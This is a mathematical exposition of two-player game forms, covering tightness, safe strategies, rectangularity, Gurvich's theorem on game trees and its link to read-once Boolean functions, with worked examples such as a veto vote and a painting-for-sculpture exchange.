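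Suppose Alice ranks the deals 12, 11, 22, 21, from best to worst, and Bob ranks them 22, 11, 21, 12. To find her safest range, Alice starts with all four deals and works from worst to best, removing each deal if she can still force what remains. She can remove 21, because she can force {11, 12, 22}. She can't then remove 22, because she can't force {11, 12}. She can remove 11, because she can force {12, 22}, but she can't remove 12 as well. Her lexicographically safe strategy is to ask for sculpture 2 for either painting. The usual criterion doesn't distinguish this strategy from "same number", because the worst outcome of both is 22.

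Bob's favorite deal in {12, 22} is 22, so w is 22 and S is {11, 12}. Bob can keep the outcome outside S by asking for painting 2 in return for either sculpture. This gives an equilibrium in which they exchange painting 2 for sculpture 2. Bob could also get 22 by choosing "same number", but Alice would then switch to "sculpture 1 for either" and get 11, which she prefers. So Bob needs the best reply to Alice's safe strategy that also gives her no reason to switch.

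The proof also works with the players' roles reversed. Bob's lexicographically safe strategy is "same number", with range {11, 22}. Alice prefers 11 in that range, and asking for sculpture 1 for either painting gives a second equilibrium, with outcome 11. In the theorem, one player plays safe and the other adapts. If both play safe, the outcome is 22 and Alice wants to switch.

### Safe strategies can work badly together

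Gurvich and Naumova use TURN-TAKING to show that two safe strategies need not form an equilibrium. Alice likes b best and c least, and Bob prefers b to c. Alice's safe strategy is to take a, because this rules out c. Bob's is to pick b if Alice lets him choose. Together these strategies produce a, but Alice would do better to let Bob choose, since he would pick b.

The game has two equilibria. In the first, Alice lets Bob choose and he picks b. In the second, she takes a because Bob plans to pick c. He would not want to carry out this plan if she let him choose, but she doesn't, so he gains nothing by changing it. If b is Bob's favorite outcome too, both players prefer the first equilibrium.

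In the bargaining example, each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other plays safe, since Alice then gets 11 instead of 22 and Bob gets 22 instead of 11. Gurvich and Naumova considered whether this might always be true, by analogy with stable matchings, where it matters which side makes the proposals. In TURN-TAKING, however, Bob prefers the equilibrium based on his own safe strategy if b is his favorite outcome, so it is not always true.

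VETO shows that safe strategies can lead to a bad outcome for both players. Suppose both want the motion to pass. Voting against it is still the safe strategy because it has the smaller range, even though it guarantees that the motion fails. If both vote against, that is an equilibrium, because neither can pass the motion by switching alone. Both voting in favor is also an equilibrium, and a better one for both players, but the construction doesn't find it. Gurvich and Naumova describe the loss as a price of stability. Tightness therefore ensures that some equilibrium exists, but not that it is a good one.

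### Rules that never leave a gap

For some kinds of rules, we can prove tightness without writing out the table. We usually take an arbitrary win-lose game and show that one player can always win. In a finite game where the players take turns and see all earlier moves, we find the winner by working backwards from the final positions.

Games of this kind can remain tight even if play can cycle forever. An endless play must be given an outcome, and Gurvich and Naumova discuss several ways to do this. The game form is tight if all endless plays count as the same outcome. It is also tight if endless plays are distinguished by the group of positions in which they get stuck, where every position in a group can be reached from every other. Gurvich and Koshevoy interpret these groups as issues in a diplomatic negotiation. Talks either move on from an issue or stall there, and stalling on different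 issues gives different outcomes. However, gaps can appear if every possible cycle of moves counts as a different outcome.

In voting by veto, each candidate has a resistance, which is the number of vetoes needed to eliminate that candidate, and each of two voters has a fixed number of vetoes to distribute. The vote is tight if the voters' vetoes add up to one less than the total resistance of all the candidates. However the candidates are divided into those Alice wants and those Bob wants, at least one voter then has enough vetoes to eliminate all the candidates the other wants. Otherwise each would be at least one veto short, and the total resistance would exceed the total number of vetoes by at least two. The small veto vote between three candidates is tight by this test, since its two vetoes are one less than its total resistance of three.

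Monotone bargaining, the general version of the exchange of paintings and sculptures, is tight for any number of items. The restriction on what the players may ask for also ensures that every pair of strategies produces at least one deal. With ten items each, each player has 92,378 strategies, but there are only 100 possible deals. Alice can still find her safe strategy quickly, because she needs to test at most 100 sets of deals. To test a set, she goes through her items in order and assigns each one the lowest-ranked item of Bob's that gives a deal in the set and is not ranked below the last item she assigned. If she can do this for every item, she can force the set.

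Gurvich and Koshevoy describe another procedure, which two people could use to choose, say, a restaurant. Each either names a restaurant or says "any". If they name different restaurants, there is no agreement. If one names a restaurant and the other says "any", they go to the one named, and if both say "any", the rules select a restaurant. This procedure is tight. Without the "any" option, it would have a gap, because neither person could guarantee an agreement and neither could guarantee that there would be none. The option closes the gap because either person can guarantee an agreement by saying "any".

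Geometry can also produce tightness. Suppose a square map is divided into regions, and at most three regions meet at any point. Alice chooses a chain of regions from the west side to the east side, and Bob chooses one from north to south. The two chains must share a region, and a shared region is the outcome. However we divide the regions between the two players, either Alice's regions connect west to east or Bob's connect north to south. For the same reason, the board game Hex cannot end in a draw.

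### How long the test takes

For a table with few outcomes, we can check every set. Twenty outcomes give about a million sets, which a computer can check quickly. But the number of sets doubles with each additional outcome, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

The best general method comes from the study of dual hypergraphs. In 1996 Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published two algorithms for testing duality. Applied here, the simpler one picks an outcome and splits the problem into two smaller ones, one for sets that contain the outcome and one for sets that don't, then splits those in the same way. The faster algorithm takes at most N^O(log N / log log N) steps, where N is the size of the input. The exponent grows slowly with N, so this quasi-polynomial bound is worse than any polynomial but far better than an exponential.

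Gurvich and Naumova list a polynomial-time test for tightness as an important open problem, and no one has found one since. *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (Elbassioni, 2026) describes the exact complexity of testing duality as still open. Restricting the problem to tables doesn't make it easier, because a polynomial-time test for tightness would also give one for duality. If every set in one family overlaps every set in another, we can make a table by writing a shared outcome in each cell. If the families are also dual and no set contains another from the same family, the table's ranges are exactly the original sets.

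Two results from October 2026 suggest that a polynomial test is unlikely. In *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026) translate 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a test for duality. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold together, where each condition is met if at least one of three stated values is correct. The translation produces hypergraphs of size 2^O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)), so a polynomial test for duality would let us solve 3SAT in time of the same form. The exponent in that running time grows more slowly than n, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out any such algorithm for 3SAT. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore conclude that no polynomial test exists if the hypothesis is true.

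But the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Two papers refuted it in the same month, as *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) recounts. Kobayashi and colleagues' conclusion is therefore no longer supported, although their translation remains valid. The running time that *Lowered crossover points* gives is 2^O(n log log n / √log n), only slightly better than exponential. A polynomial test for duality would give a much faster 3SAT algorithm. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues consider a weaker hypothesis plausible, that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^O(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The algorithm from a polynomial duality test would refute this too, for example with ε = 1/4.

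Elbassioni proved, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that neither of Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms is polynomial, by constructing inputs on which each makes more than polynomially many recursive calls. Before this, it had seemed possible that a better analysis would show them to be polynomial, because both had performed much better in practice than their theoretical limits suggested. The proof applies only to particular algorithms, so a different one might still be polynomial.

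Tightness is easier to test for many tables than in the general case. Kobayashi and colleagues list several restrictions under which we can find all the minimal transversals in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the answer, such as a fixed limit on the size of the edges. For instance, if none of Bob's strategies leaves more than three outcomes open, we can test tightness in polynomial time however many strategies he has. *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (Mary, 2024) covers many of the known easy cases with a single condition, a limit on how intricately the edges can overlap.

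### Infinite games and restricted payoffs

The equivalence between tightness and Nash-solvability can fail when there are infinitely many strategies. Suppose Alice can choose any natural number as the outcome and Bob has only one strategy. There are no gaps, because Alice can force the outcome into any non-empty set. But if she always prefers a larger number, she has no best choice, so the game has no equilibrium.

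Abdou's *Solvability of Two-Player Game Forms with Infinite Sets of Strategies* deals with such cases by restricting the payoff functions and adapting the definition of tightness to match. For instance, the definition may cover only sets of outcomes in a suitable collection. Abdou also considers a tight game form that the same two players repeat forever, so that each outcome is an infinite sequence. The repeated game form is tight for all Borel sets, which include practically every set of sequences one is likely to describe. For each Borel set, either Alice can force the sequence into the set or Bob can keep it out.

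Conditions that are equivalent for ordinary finite game forms can also differ when payoffs are restricted. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* studies outcomes that are lists of numbers, with payoffs calculated as weighted sums of those numbers. Tightness, suitably extended to these outcomes, still guarantees an equilibrium in every zero-sum game, but not in every game. In a mean payoff game, for example, the players move around a network until they repeat a cycle forever, and each receives the average payment along that cycle. These games always have an equilibrium if they are zero-sum, but there is a non-zero-sum example without one in which each player controls only three positions.

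### Do mixed strategies close the gaps?

One could object that gaps appear only because we have limited the players to pure strategies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium if players can randomize. For any set X, let v be the highest probability of X that Alice can guarantee with a mixed strategy. By the theorem, Bob has a mixed strategy that keeps the probability of X from exceeding v, so there is no gap between what Alice can guarantee and what Bob can prevent.

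However, the coin toss in MATCHING showed that a player can guarantee a probability of X without guaranteeing X. Randomizing doesn't allow Alice to force any new set. If v is 1, some lottery over her rows produces X with certainty whatever Bob does. Every row that the lottery might select must then lead to X against every column, so Alice could have forced X by choosing any one of these rows. Similarly, if v is 0, Bob can force the complement of X with a pure strategy. The gaps are therefore exactly the sets for which v lies strictly between 0 and 1, and allowing mixed strategies doesn't remove them.

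The minimax theorem also provides a measure of how favorable a gap is to each player. At the dinner table, Alice can toss a coin to ensure a probability of one half that the wine suits the food. If there were three dishes and three wines, each suited to a different dish, she could ensure only one third, and Bob could ensure a clash with probability two thirds. These numbers are useful if the same decision is repeated many times. Over a year of dinners, Alice can be nearly sure that the wine will suit the food about half the time or more. For a decision made only once, such as whether to shut down a reactor, a probability of one half still leaves the result to chance.

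Mixed strategies also depend on secrecy. Alice's coin toss protects her only if Bob can't see how it landed before he chooses. In a tight game form, she could announce her strategy in advance and still force everything on her list, which is why Gurvich and Koshevoy emphasize that players in monotone bargaining don't need to hide or randomize their strategies. Randomizing also requires us to know how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, so that we can compare a certain outcome with a lottery. A ranking of the outcomes is enough to find an equilibrium in pure strategies.

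## How to test whether an outcome divides into separate contributions

Rules without gaps can still leave it unclear who contributed what. VETO has no gaps, but suppose an outsider hears that the motion failed and then learns that Alice voted in favor. The outsider can now conclude that Bob voted against, so learning her vote changes what can be concluded about his. In TURN-TAKING, once the outcome is known, learning one player's choice never changes what can be concluded about the other's. If the outcome is a, for example, Alice must have chosen top, and Bob's plan could have been either one.

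A game form is rectangular if, whenever the strategy pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) lead to the same outcome, (x, y′) and (x′, y) also lead to that outcome. In a table with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns, the cells that contain a given outcome are then all the cells where a certain set of rows meets a certain set of columns. These rows and columns needn't be next to each other.

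To test a table, we look for two cells in different rows and different columns that contain the same outcome, and then check whether the other two corners of the rectangle they span also contain it. TURN-TAKING and INDEPENDENT have no such cells, so they pass. MATCHING fails because a is in the top left and bottom right, but the other two corners contain b. VETO fails because a is in the top right and bottom left, but the bottom right contains b. In every failure, either one of the other corners differs from the matching pair, as in VETO, or both do, as in MATCHING. When both differ, they may also differ from each other.

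The type of failure in VETO is overdetermination. If both players vote against the motion, only a joint switch could have saved it. This can't happen in a rectangular game form. Suppose the outcome at (x, y) would stay the same if Alice alone switched to x′, and also if Bob alone switched to y′. Then (x′, y) and (x, y′) lead to the same outcome, so (x′, y′) does too. So if a joint switch would have changed the outcome, at least one player could have changed it alone and therefore passes the but-for test.

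### One outcome in common

We can also run the test on outcome ranges. The range of a row x and the range of a column y always share at least one outcome, the one in the cell where x and y meet. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* calls the pair (x, y) simple if the two ranges share no other outcome. A game form is rectangular exactly when all its strategy pairs are simple.

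To prove this, suppose first that the game form is rectangular and that some outcome p belongs to the ranges of both x and y. Then p appears in row x, say at (x, y′), and in column y, say at (x′, y). By rectangularity, p also appears at (x, y), so the two ranges share only the outcome at (x, y). Conversely, suppose all pairs are simple and that (x, y) and (x′, y′) both lead to p. Then p belongs to the ranges of both x and y′. These ranges share only the outcome at (x, y′), so that outcome is p. The same argument shows that (x′, y) leads to p.

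In MATCHING no pair is simple, because all four ranges are {a, b}. In VETO every pair is simple except the one in which both vote in favor. In the veto vote between three candidates, the six pairs in which Alice and Bob strike different candidates are simple. If both strike a, however, both ranges are {b, c}, so we need the tie-breaking rule to know who wins. In the exchange of paintings and sculptures, only the middle cell is not simple, and that is where a rule was needed to select one of two deals. These last two games are tight but not rectangular.

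When all pairs are simple, outcome p occurs exactly when Alice chooses a row whose range contains p and Bob chooses a column whose range contains p. The two conditions can be very unequal. For outcome a in TURN-TAKING, Alice must choose top and Bob may do anything, so the whole contribution is hers.

In a rectangular game form, no range strictly contains another. Suppose the range of x′ contained the range of x and also some outcome p outside it. A column that meets x′ in p shares only p with the range of x′, because the pair is simple. The column must also share an outcome with the range of x. That outcome would have to be p, since the range of x lies inside the range of x′, but p is not in the range of x. The procedure for listing forceable sets therefore never crosses out a range in a rectangular game form, although it did cross out the range of the vote in favor in VETO. A player's smallest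 forceable sets are exactly the ranges.

The ranges also determine every cell, since each row and column share only the outcome in the cell where they meet. Two rectangular game forms with the same lists for Alice and for Bob are therefore the same table, apart from repeated rows and columns. The veto vote had eight different tables with identical lists, which is possible only because none of them is rectangular.

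Even if a tight game form isn't rectangular, some of its equilibria are at simple pairs. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* points out that the pair found in the proof by safest strategies is simple, because Bob's column meets Alice's range in a single outcome. In VETO, when both players want the motion to pass, the construction misses the better equilibrium, which is the only pair in the table that isn't simple.

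### Who separates which outcomes

Alice separates two outcomes if none of her strategies is compatible with both, that is, if no row contains both. Bob separates them if no column does. If Alice separates p and q, her choice of row rules out at least one of them before Bob chooses.

| | Only Alice separates | Only Bob separates | Both separate | Neither separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TURN-TAKING | a and b; a and c | b and c | | |
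| INDEPENDENT | a and c; b and d | a and b; c and d | a and d; b and c | |
| MATCHING | | | | a and b |
| VETO | | | | a and b |

For any two outcomes of a rectangular game form, at least one player separates them. If neither player separated p and q, some row would contain both and some column would contain both. That row and column would share two outcomes, so their strategy pair wouldn't be simple. The converse also holds, because a strategy pair that isn't simple gives two outcomes that neither player separates. So a table is rectangular exactly when the last column above is empty.

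This gives a map of who controls which distinction. In the dinner version of INDEPENDENT, a is meat with red wine, b is meat with white, c is fish with red, and d is fish with white. Alice alone separates a from c, which differ only in the food, and Bob alone separates a from b, which differ only in the wine. Both players separate a from d, which differ in both, so we cannot credit that distinction to either player alone. The gap was also between a and d, because they are the two dinners in which the wine suits the food.

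If Bob chooses the wine after hearing what Alice will cook, he has four plans instead of two. One of them, serving red with meat and white with fish, is compatible with both a and d, so Bob no longer separates these outcomes and only Alice does. If Alice chose second, only Bob would separate them. Moving in turn closes the gap and assigns the distinction between a and d to whoever moves first.

### Gurvich's theorem

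Every positional game form is rectangular because each outcome in a game tree depends on one condition per player. The outcome occurs exactly when each player, at each of their own positions on the path to it, chooses the move that stays on the path.

The same fact is basic to communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute a function when each holds part of the input. Their protocol is a tree of messages. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity and Applications* (2022) prove by induction on the tree's depth that the input pairs leading to any given endpoint form a rectangle. If it takes at least t rectangles to divide the function's table so that the function is constant on each, then any protocol needs at least log₂ t bits on some inputs.

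We can show that positional game forms are also tight by working backwards through the tree. By Gurvich's theorem, the converse holds too, so a game form is positional if and only if it is tight and rectangular. If a table passes both tests, we could therefore replace the simultaneous choices with a game in which the players move one at a time and see everything that has happened.

The theorem holds for any number of players under the following definitions. A game form is rectangular if, whenever two strategy profiles lead to the same outcome, so does every profile that takes each player's strategy from one or the other. It is tight if, for every coalition and every set of outcomes, either the coalition can force the outcome to be in the set or the remaining players can force it to be outside. Gurvich shows that for rectangular game forms we need to check the tightness condition only for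 single players against everyone else. With ten players, we can divide the group into two opposing coalitions in 511 ways, but we need to check only ten of them.

The theorem assumes that every endpoint of the tree is a different outcome, and it would be false without this assumption. Suppose Alice votes first in VETO. If she votes against, the motion fails, and if she votes in favor, Bob decides. This game has the same table as VETO, which isn't rectangular. The theorem doesn't apply because two endpoints, one after Alice's vote and one after Bob's, have the same outcome. *Polynomial algorithms computing two lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (2021) obtains VETO from a graph without cycles instead of a tree, in which different paths can lead to the same endpoint.

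Gurvich proved the theorem in a doctoral thesis in Moscow in 1978 and published it in a Soviet journal in 1982. Joseph Abdou gave another proof in *Rectangularity and Tightness* (1998), which states the theorem for "free" game trees, those whose endpoints all have different outcomes. Abdou also concluded that every tight and rectangular game form is Nash-solvable, since working backwards through the tree gives an equilibrium. Tightness alone is enough for two players but not for more. In *Tight and Effectively Rectangular Game Forms*, from the same year, Abdou showed that tight game forms that are "effectively rectangular" are also Nash-solvable.

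A tree also makes a game easier to solve. David Gale noticed in 1953 that working backwards through a tree has the same effect as repeatedly discarding from its table any strategy that never does better than another. We can therefore solve any game on a positional game form this way, whatever the preferences. But not every table that can be solved this way comes from a tree, since two of the eight tables for the veto vote are exceptions.

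### Why exactly one player separates each pair

In a tree, the paths from the start to any two outcomes share some positions and then part. The player who moves at the last shared position can choose only one of the two branches, so no strategy of that player is compatible with both outcomes. Any other player can follow the shared path and then play toward whichever of the two outcomes lies on the branch reached. This strategy is compatible with both outcomes because its instructions for the two branches apply at different positions and so never conflict. Exactly one player therefore separates each pair of outcomes.

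In Gurvich's three-player example, Carol chooses whether Alice picks between a and b or Bob picks between c and d. Alice separates a from b, Bob separates c from d, and Carol separates the other four pairs of outcomes.

By Gurvich's theorem, every tight and rectangular game form has this property. For two players, we can also prove it directly, and the proof shows how a doubly separated pair produces a gap. Suppose the game form is tight and rectangular, but both players separate p and q.

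1. Choose a row x whose range contains p and a row x′ whose range contains q. Let U contain all the outcomes in these two ranges except p and q.
2. If Alice cannot force U, then by tightness Bob has a column whose range lies outside U. This column must meet row x in p and row x′ in q, because these are the only outcomes in the two ranges that lie outside U and Alice separates p from q. So the column contains both p and q, although Bob was supposed to separate them.
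3. Alice can therefore force U with some row x″. Give every outcome one point for being in the range of x and one for being in the range of x′, and take away one if it is in the range of x″. No outcome has a negative score, because everything in the range of x″ is in at least one of the other two.
4. Each of Bob's ranges contains exactly one outcome from each of these three rows, so its scores add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It therefore contains exactly one outcome with a positive score.
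5. Let W be the set of outcomes with positive scores, which includes p and q. Bob cannot keep the outcome outside W, so Alice can force W with some row. A column that contains p has no other member of W, so the row must contain p. For the same reason it must contain q, although Alice was supposed to separate them.

For a and d in INDEPENDENT, U is {b, c}. Alice cannot force {b, c}, and Bob cannot force {a, d}, so the proof stops at step 2, at the gap we found earlier.

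### Rebuilding the tree

If a table comes from a tree, we can recover the tree from the map of separations. Gurvich gives the following table with six outcomes, here relabeled a to f. Bob has five strategies, numbered 1 to 5.

| | Bob: 1 | Bob: 2 | Bob: 3 | Bob: 4 | Bob: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | a | b | c | b | c |
| **Alice: middle** | a | d | d | e | e |
| **Alice: bottom** | a | d | d | f | f |

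Alice's ranges are {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {a, d, f}. Bob's are {a}, {b, d}, {c, d}, {b, e, f} and {c, e, f}. Every row shares exactly one outcome with every column, so the table is rectangular. By looking up each pair in the ranges, we find who separates it:

| | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| **b** | | Bob | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| **c** | | | Alice | Alice | Alice |
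| **d** | | | | Bob | Bob |
| **e** | | | | | Alice |

We draw a point for each outcome and a line between every two points, and label each line with the player who separates those two outcomes. The player who moves first in the tree separates any two outcomes that follow different first moves. If we erase that player's lines, the outcomes must therefore fall into disconnected pieces, one for each first move.

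1. We start with all six outcomes. If we erase Bob's lines, a has no lines left, while Alice's lines still connect b, c, d, e and f. So Bob moves first, and either picks a or continues.
2. Among b, c, d, e and f, we erase Alice's lines. The pieces are {b, c} and {d, e, f}, so Alice chooses between them.
3. Bob separates b from c, so he chooses between these two if Alice picked {b, c}.
4. In {d, e, f}, erasing Bob's lines leaves only the line between e and f. So Bob either picks d or lets Alice choose.
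5. Alice separates e from f, so she makes the last choice.

At most one player can move at each stage. If all the lines between the pieces belong to Bob, his lines alone connect all the outcomes, so erasing Alice's cannot split them. The tree is therefore unique, except that the table doesn't show whether a player made one choice among three options or two choices in a row. Gurvich and Naumova (2026), in *On Gallai d-colored circulants*, avoid this ambiguity by using reduced trees, in which no player moves twice in a row and every position offers at least two moves.

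We still have to check that the table contains every strategy the tree allows. For example, suppose Alice chooses one of three dishes and Bob, after hearing her choice, chooses one of two wines. Bob has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. If we remove his plan to serve red with every dish, any two dinners with red wine are still compatible with one of his other plans, so the map of separations stays the same and leads to the same tree. But Bob can no longer guarantee red wine, and Alice cannot guarantee white, so the table has a gap.

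If there were only two dishes, the map alone would show that a plan was missing. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* includes such a table among its rectangular game forms that aren't tight. In the dinner example, Bob can serve red with both dishes, the suitable wine with each or the unsuitable wine with each, but he can't serve white with both. Neither player then has a plan compatible with both meat with white wine and fish with white wine, so both players separate these outcomes.

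We can check for missing strategies by counting them. To count a player's strategies, we start at the endpoints, which each count as 1, and work backwards, adding the branches' numbers at that player's positions and multiplying them at the other player's. In the six-outcome example, Alice has one strategy after {b, c} and two after {d, e, f}, so she has three in all. Bob has two strategies after each, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, plus picking a at the start, so he has five. The table has three different rows and five different columns, so no strategies are missing. Counting is enough because every row and column of a rectangular table with this map must be one of the tree's strategies.

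### The pinwheel

A table can be rectangular, and have exactly one separator for every pair of outcomes, without coming from any tree. Suppose Alice and Bob send their dinner orders to a caterer at the same time. As in INDEPENDENT, Alice can order meat or fish, and Bob can order red or white wine. But Bob can also ask for whichever wine suits the food, and Alice can ask for whichever food clashes with the wine. If they both make these requests, the caterer can't fill either order and sends pizza instead (outcome e).

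| | Bob: red | Bob: wine that suits | Bob: white |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: meat** | a | a | b |
| **Alice: food that clashes** | c | e | b |
| **Alice: fish** | c | d | d |

The blocks for a, b, c and d surround the central e like the blades of a pinwheel. Each is one cell wide and two cells long, so the table is rectangular. The four corners form the table INDEPENDENT, in which both players separated a from d and b from c. Bob's new strategy is compatible with both a and d, so he no longer separates them. Alice's new strategy is compatible with both b and c, so she no longer separates those. As a result, each of the ten pairs of outcomes has exactly one separator. Alice separates a from c, d and e, and d from b and e. Bob separates b from a, c and e, and c from d and e.

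The table still isn't tight. Alice's ranges are {a, b}, {b, c, e} and {c, d}, and Bob's are {a, c}, {a, d, e} and {b, d}. Bob can force {a, d, e} by asking for a wine that suits the food, but Alice cannot. Neither player can force its complement, {b, c}, a clash without pizza, so {a, d, e} is a gap. The other gap is {a, d}, a suitable wine without pizza. Each player can force 15 of the 32 sets of outcomes, so these are the only two gaps.

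By Gurvich's theorem, no tree produces this table. The rebuilding procedure fails at the first move. If we erase Alice's lines, Bob's still connect a to b, b to c, c to d, and e to both b and c. If we erase Bob's lines, Alice's still connect c to a, a to d, d to b, and e to both a and d. The outcomes stay in one piece in both cases, so neither player can have moved first.

The pinwheel shows that the map of separations doesn't settle how control is divided between the players. For every two outcomes, there is a single player whose strategy rules out at least one of them. But if Alice wins when the wine suits the food and Bob wins otherwise, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because Alice can reply to every column with a or d, and Bob can reply to every row with b or c.

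### The forbidden patterns

The pinwheel's four outcomes a, b, c and d are enough to show that it does not come from a tree. Bob separates the pairs a–b, b–c and c–d, while Alice separates c–a, a–d and d–b. If we draw a line for each player between the outcomes that player separates, each player's lines connect all four outcomes. Gurvich and Naumova denote this pattern by Π. It cannot occur in a tree, because the paths to any four outcomes first split at some position. The player who moves there separates every pair on different branches, so the other player's lines cannot connect all four outcomes.

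A second pattern, Δ, consists of three outcomes in which a different player separates each pair, so it requires at least three players. Δ cannot occur in a tree. Where the paths to three outcomes first split, at least one path separates from the other two, so the player who moves there separates two of the three pairs. *The Δ-conjecture for CIS d-graphs* (Liu and Tang, 2026) proves a conjecture about Δ from Gurvich's 1978 thesis.

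Gurvich (2007), in *Decomposing complete edge-chromatic graphs and hypergraphs*, shows that Π and Δ are the only obstacles to rebuilding a tree from a map in which one player separates each pair. If the procedure gets stuck because the outcomes remain connected whichever player's lines we erase, the map must contain Π or Δ. Maps with neither pattern correspond one-to-one to reduced game trees. However, the patterns concern only the map. The dinner with a missing plan still has a gap, even though it contains neither Π nor Δ.

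The same kind of tree appears outside game theory. Gurvich and Naumova note that a symbolic ultrametric, which labels each pair of leaves in a tree according to their last common ancestor, must satisfy the same two conditions.

### The link to logic

We can write a two-player game tree as a logical formula. We give each outcome a variable that is true if Alice wins and false if Bob wins. At a position where Alice moves, she can force a win if at least one branch is winning for her, so we join the branches with "or". At a position where Bob moves, she can force a win only if every branch is winning for her, so we join them with "and". TURN-TAKING becomes "a or (b and c)". The tree with six outcomes becomes "a and ((b and c) or (d and (e or f)))".

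Each variable occurs only once in these formulas, because each outcome is a single endpoint. A function of yes-or-no variables is read-once if some formula for it has this property. *Recognizing Read-Once Functions from Depth-Three Formulas* (2018) defines a minterm as a minimal set of variables whose truth makes the function true even if all the others are false. A maxterm is a minimal set whose falsity makes the function false even if all the others are true. Gurvich found that a function with a formula using only "and" and "or" is read-once exactly when every minterm shares just one variable with every maxterm. This test closely resembles the one for rectangular game forms.

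In a game form, the minterms are the smallest sets of outcomes that Alice can force. If the game form is tight, the maxterms are the smallest sets that Bob can force. The condition that a minterm and a maxterm share one variable then means that a row and a column share one outcome, so for two players the theorem about trees and the theorem about formulas describe the same structure.

The veto vote between three candidates fails the test. Alice can force the outcome to be one of any two candidates, so her function is "(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)", which is true when at least two of the variables are. Bob can do the same, so {a, b} is both a minterm and a maxterm. This minterm and maxterm share two variables, so no formula for the function can use each variable only once. We can shorten the formula to "(a and (b or c)) or (b and c)", but b and c still occur twice.

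Gurvich also found a test that needs only the minterms, which *An improvement on the complexity of factoring read-once Boolean functions* uses to recognize read-once functions. Connect two variables if some minterm contains both. In a rectangular game form, where Alice's ranges are exactly her smallest forceable sets, these are the pairs that she doesn't separate. The function is read-once if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

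- No four variables are connected in a path with no other connections among them. In the pinwheel, Alice's function is "(a and b) or (c and d) or (b and c and e)", and a–b–c–d is such a path.
- The function is normal, which means that any group of variables that are all connected to each other lies within a single minterm. The function for the veto vote violates this, because a, b and c are all connected but no minterm contains all three.

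These tests are fast. According to *Recognizing Read-Once Functions from Depth-Three Formulas*, Martin Golumbic, Aviad Mintz and Udi Rotics found an algorithm that takes about n × m steps, where n is the number of variables and m is the length of the list of minterms. By contrast, nobody knows a polynomial-time test for tightness. For a rectangular table with two players, however, we can map the separations, try to rebuild the tree and count the strategies, all in polynomial time. One row and one column that share two outcomes are enough to prove that a table isn't rectangular.

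## How to record what a choice leaves open

In a rectangular game form, we can work out every outcome range from the sets that the players can force, but in other tables we often can't. In VETO, for example, the list of forceable sets doesn't show that a vote in favor lets the other player decide.

The same problem arises with Chen and colleagues' warehouse gate, which the senior robot can open, close or delegate to the junior robot. The two robots send their commands at the same time, so we can write both versions of the gate as tables, shown here side by side.

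| | Delegation works, junior: open | Delegation works, junior: close | Delegation fails, junior: open | Delegation fails, junior: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Senior: open** | open | open | open | open |
| **Senior: close** | closed | closed | closed | closed |
| **Senior: delegate** | open | closed | closed | closed |

The robots can force the same sets whether or not delegation works, but the exact ranges differ.

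| | Forceable sets, either way | Ranges if delegation works | Ranges if delegation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | {open}; {closed}; {open, closed} | {open}; {closed}; {open, closed} | {open}; {closed} |
| Junior | {open, closed} | {open, closed} | {open, closed} |
| Both together | {open}; {closed}; {open, closed} | {open}; {closed} | {open}; {closed} |

If delegation fails, {open, closed} is on the senior robot's list of forceable sets only because it contains {closed}.

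Chen and colleagues call the exact ranges "actual powers". A set X is an actual power of a coalition if the coalition has an action that guarantees an outcome in X and leaves every outcome in X possible. A forceable set only has to meet the first condition. We can always get the forceable sets from the ranges by adding supersets, but the gate example shows that we can't always recover the ranges from the forceable sets.

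The ranges are also enough to apply both tests from the previous two sections. Tightness depends only on the forceable sets, and a table is rectangular if each of one player's ranges shares exactly one outcome with each of the other's. The gate is tight in both versions, but it is rectangular only if delegation fails.

### Which ranges can occur together

Suppose we have a list of ranges for each player and want to know whether any game form has exactly these ranges. Ciardelli (2026), in *Inquisitive Action Logic*, proves that, with two or more players, one exists if and only if the lists meet three conditions:

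1. Every player has at least one range.
2. All the players' ranges cover the same outcomes. If an outcome belongs to one of Alice's ranges, it also belongs to at least one range of every other player.
3. If we pick one range for each player, the ranges we picked have an outcome in common.

Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist (2018) had already proved an equivalent theorem for two players in *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra*. A game with one player is a special case because each strategy leads to one outcome, so every range has one member.

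Every game form meets the conditions, because each player has a strategy, each cell of a table belongs to both a row and a column, and any row and column meet in a cell.

For the converse, Ciardelli builds a game form from the lists. We number the n outcomes from 0 to n − 1. Each player picks one of their listed ranges and a number from 0 to n − 1. We add up the players' numbers, divide by n and keep the remainder. If the outcome with that number lies in all the ranges the players picked, it occurs. Otherwise, the lowest-numbered outcome that these ranges share occurs. Condition 3 guarantees that they share at least one.

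We still have to check that Alice's strategies have the right ranges. If she picks the range A, the outcome always lies in A. Any outcome u in A can also occur, whatever number she picked. By condition 2, every other player can pick a range that contains u, and together they can always choose numbers that make the remainder equal to the number of u. The range of her strategy is therefore exactly A. For infinite sets of outcomes, Ciardelli replaces addition with the operation of a mathematical group, which serves the same purpose.

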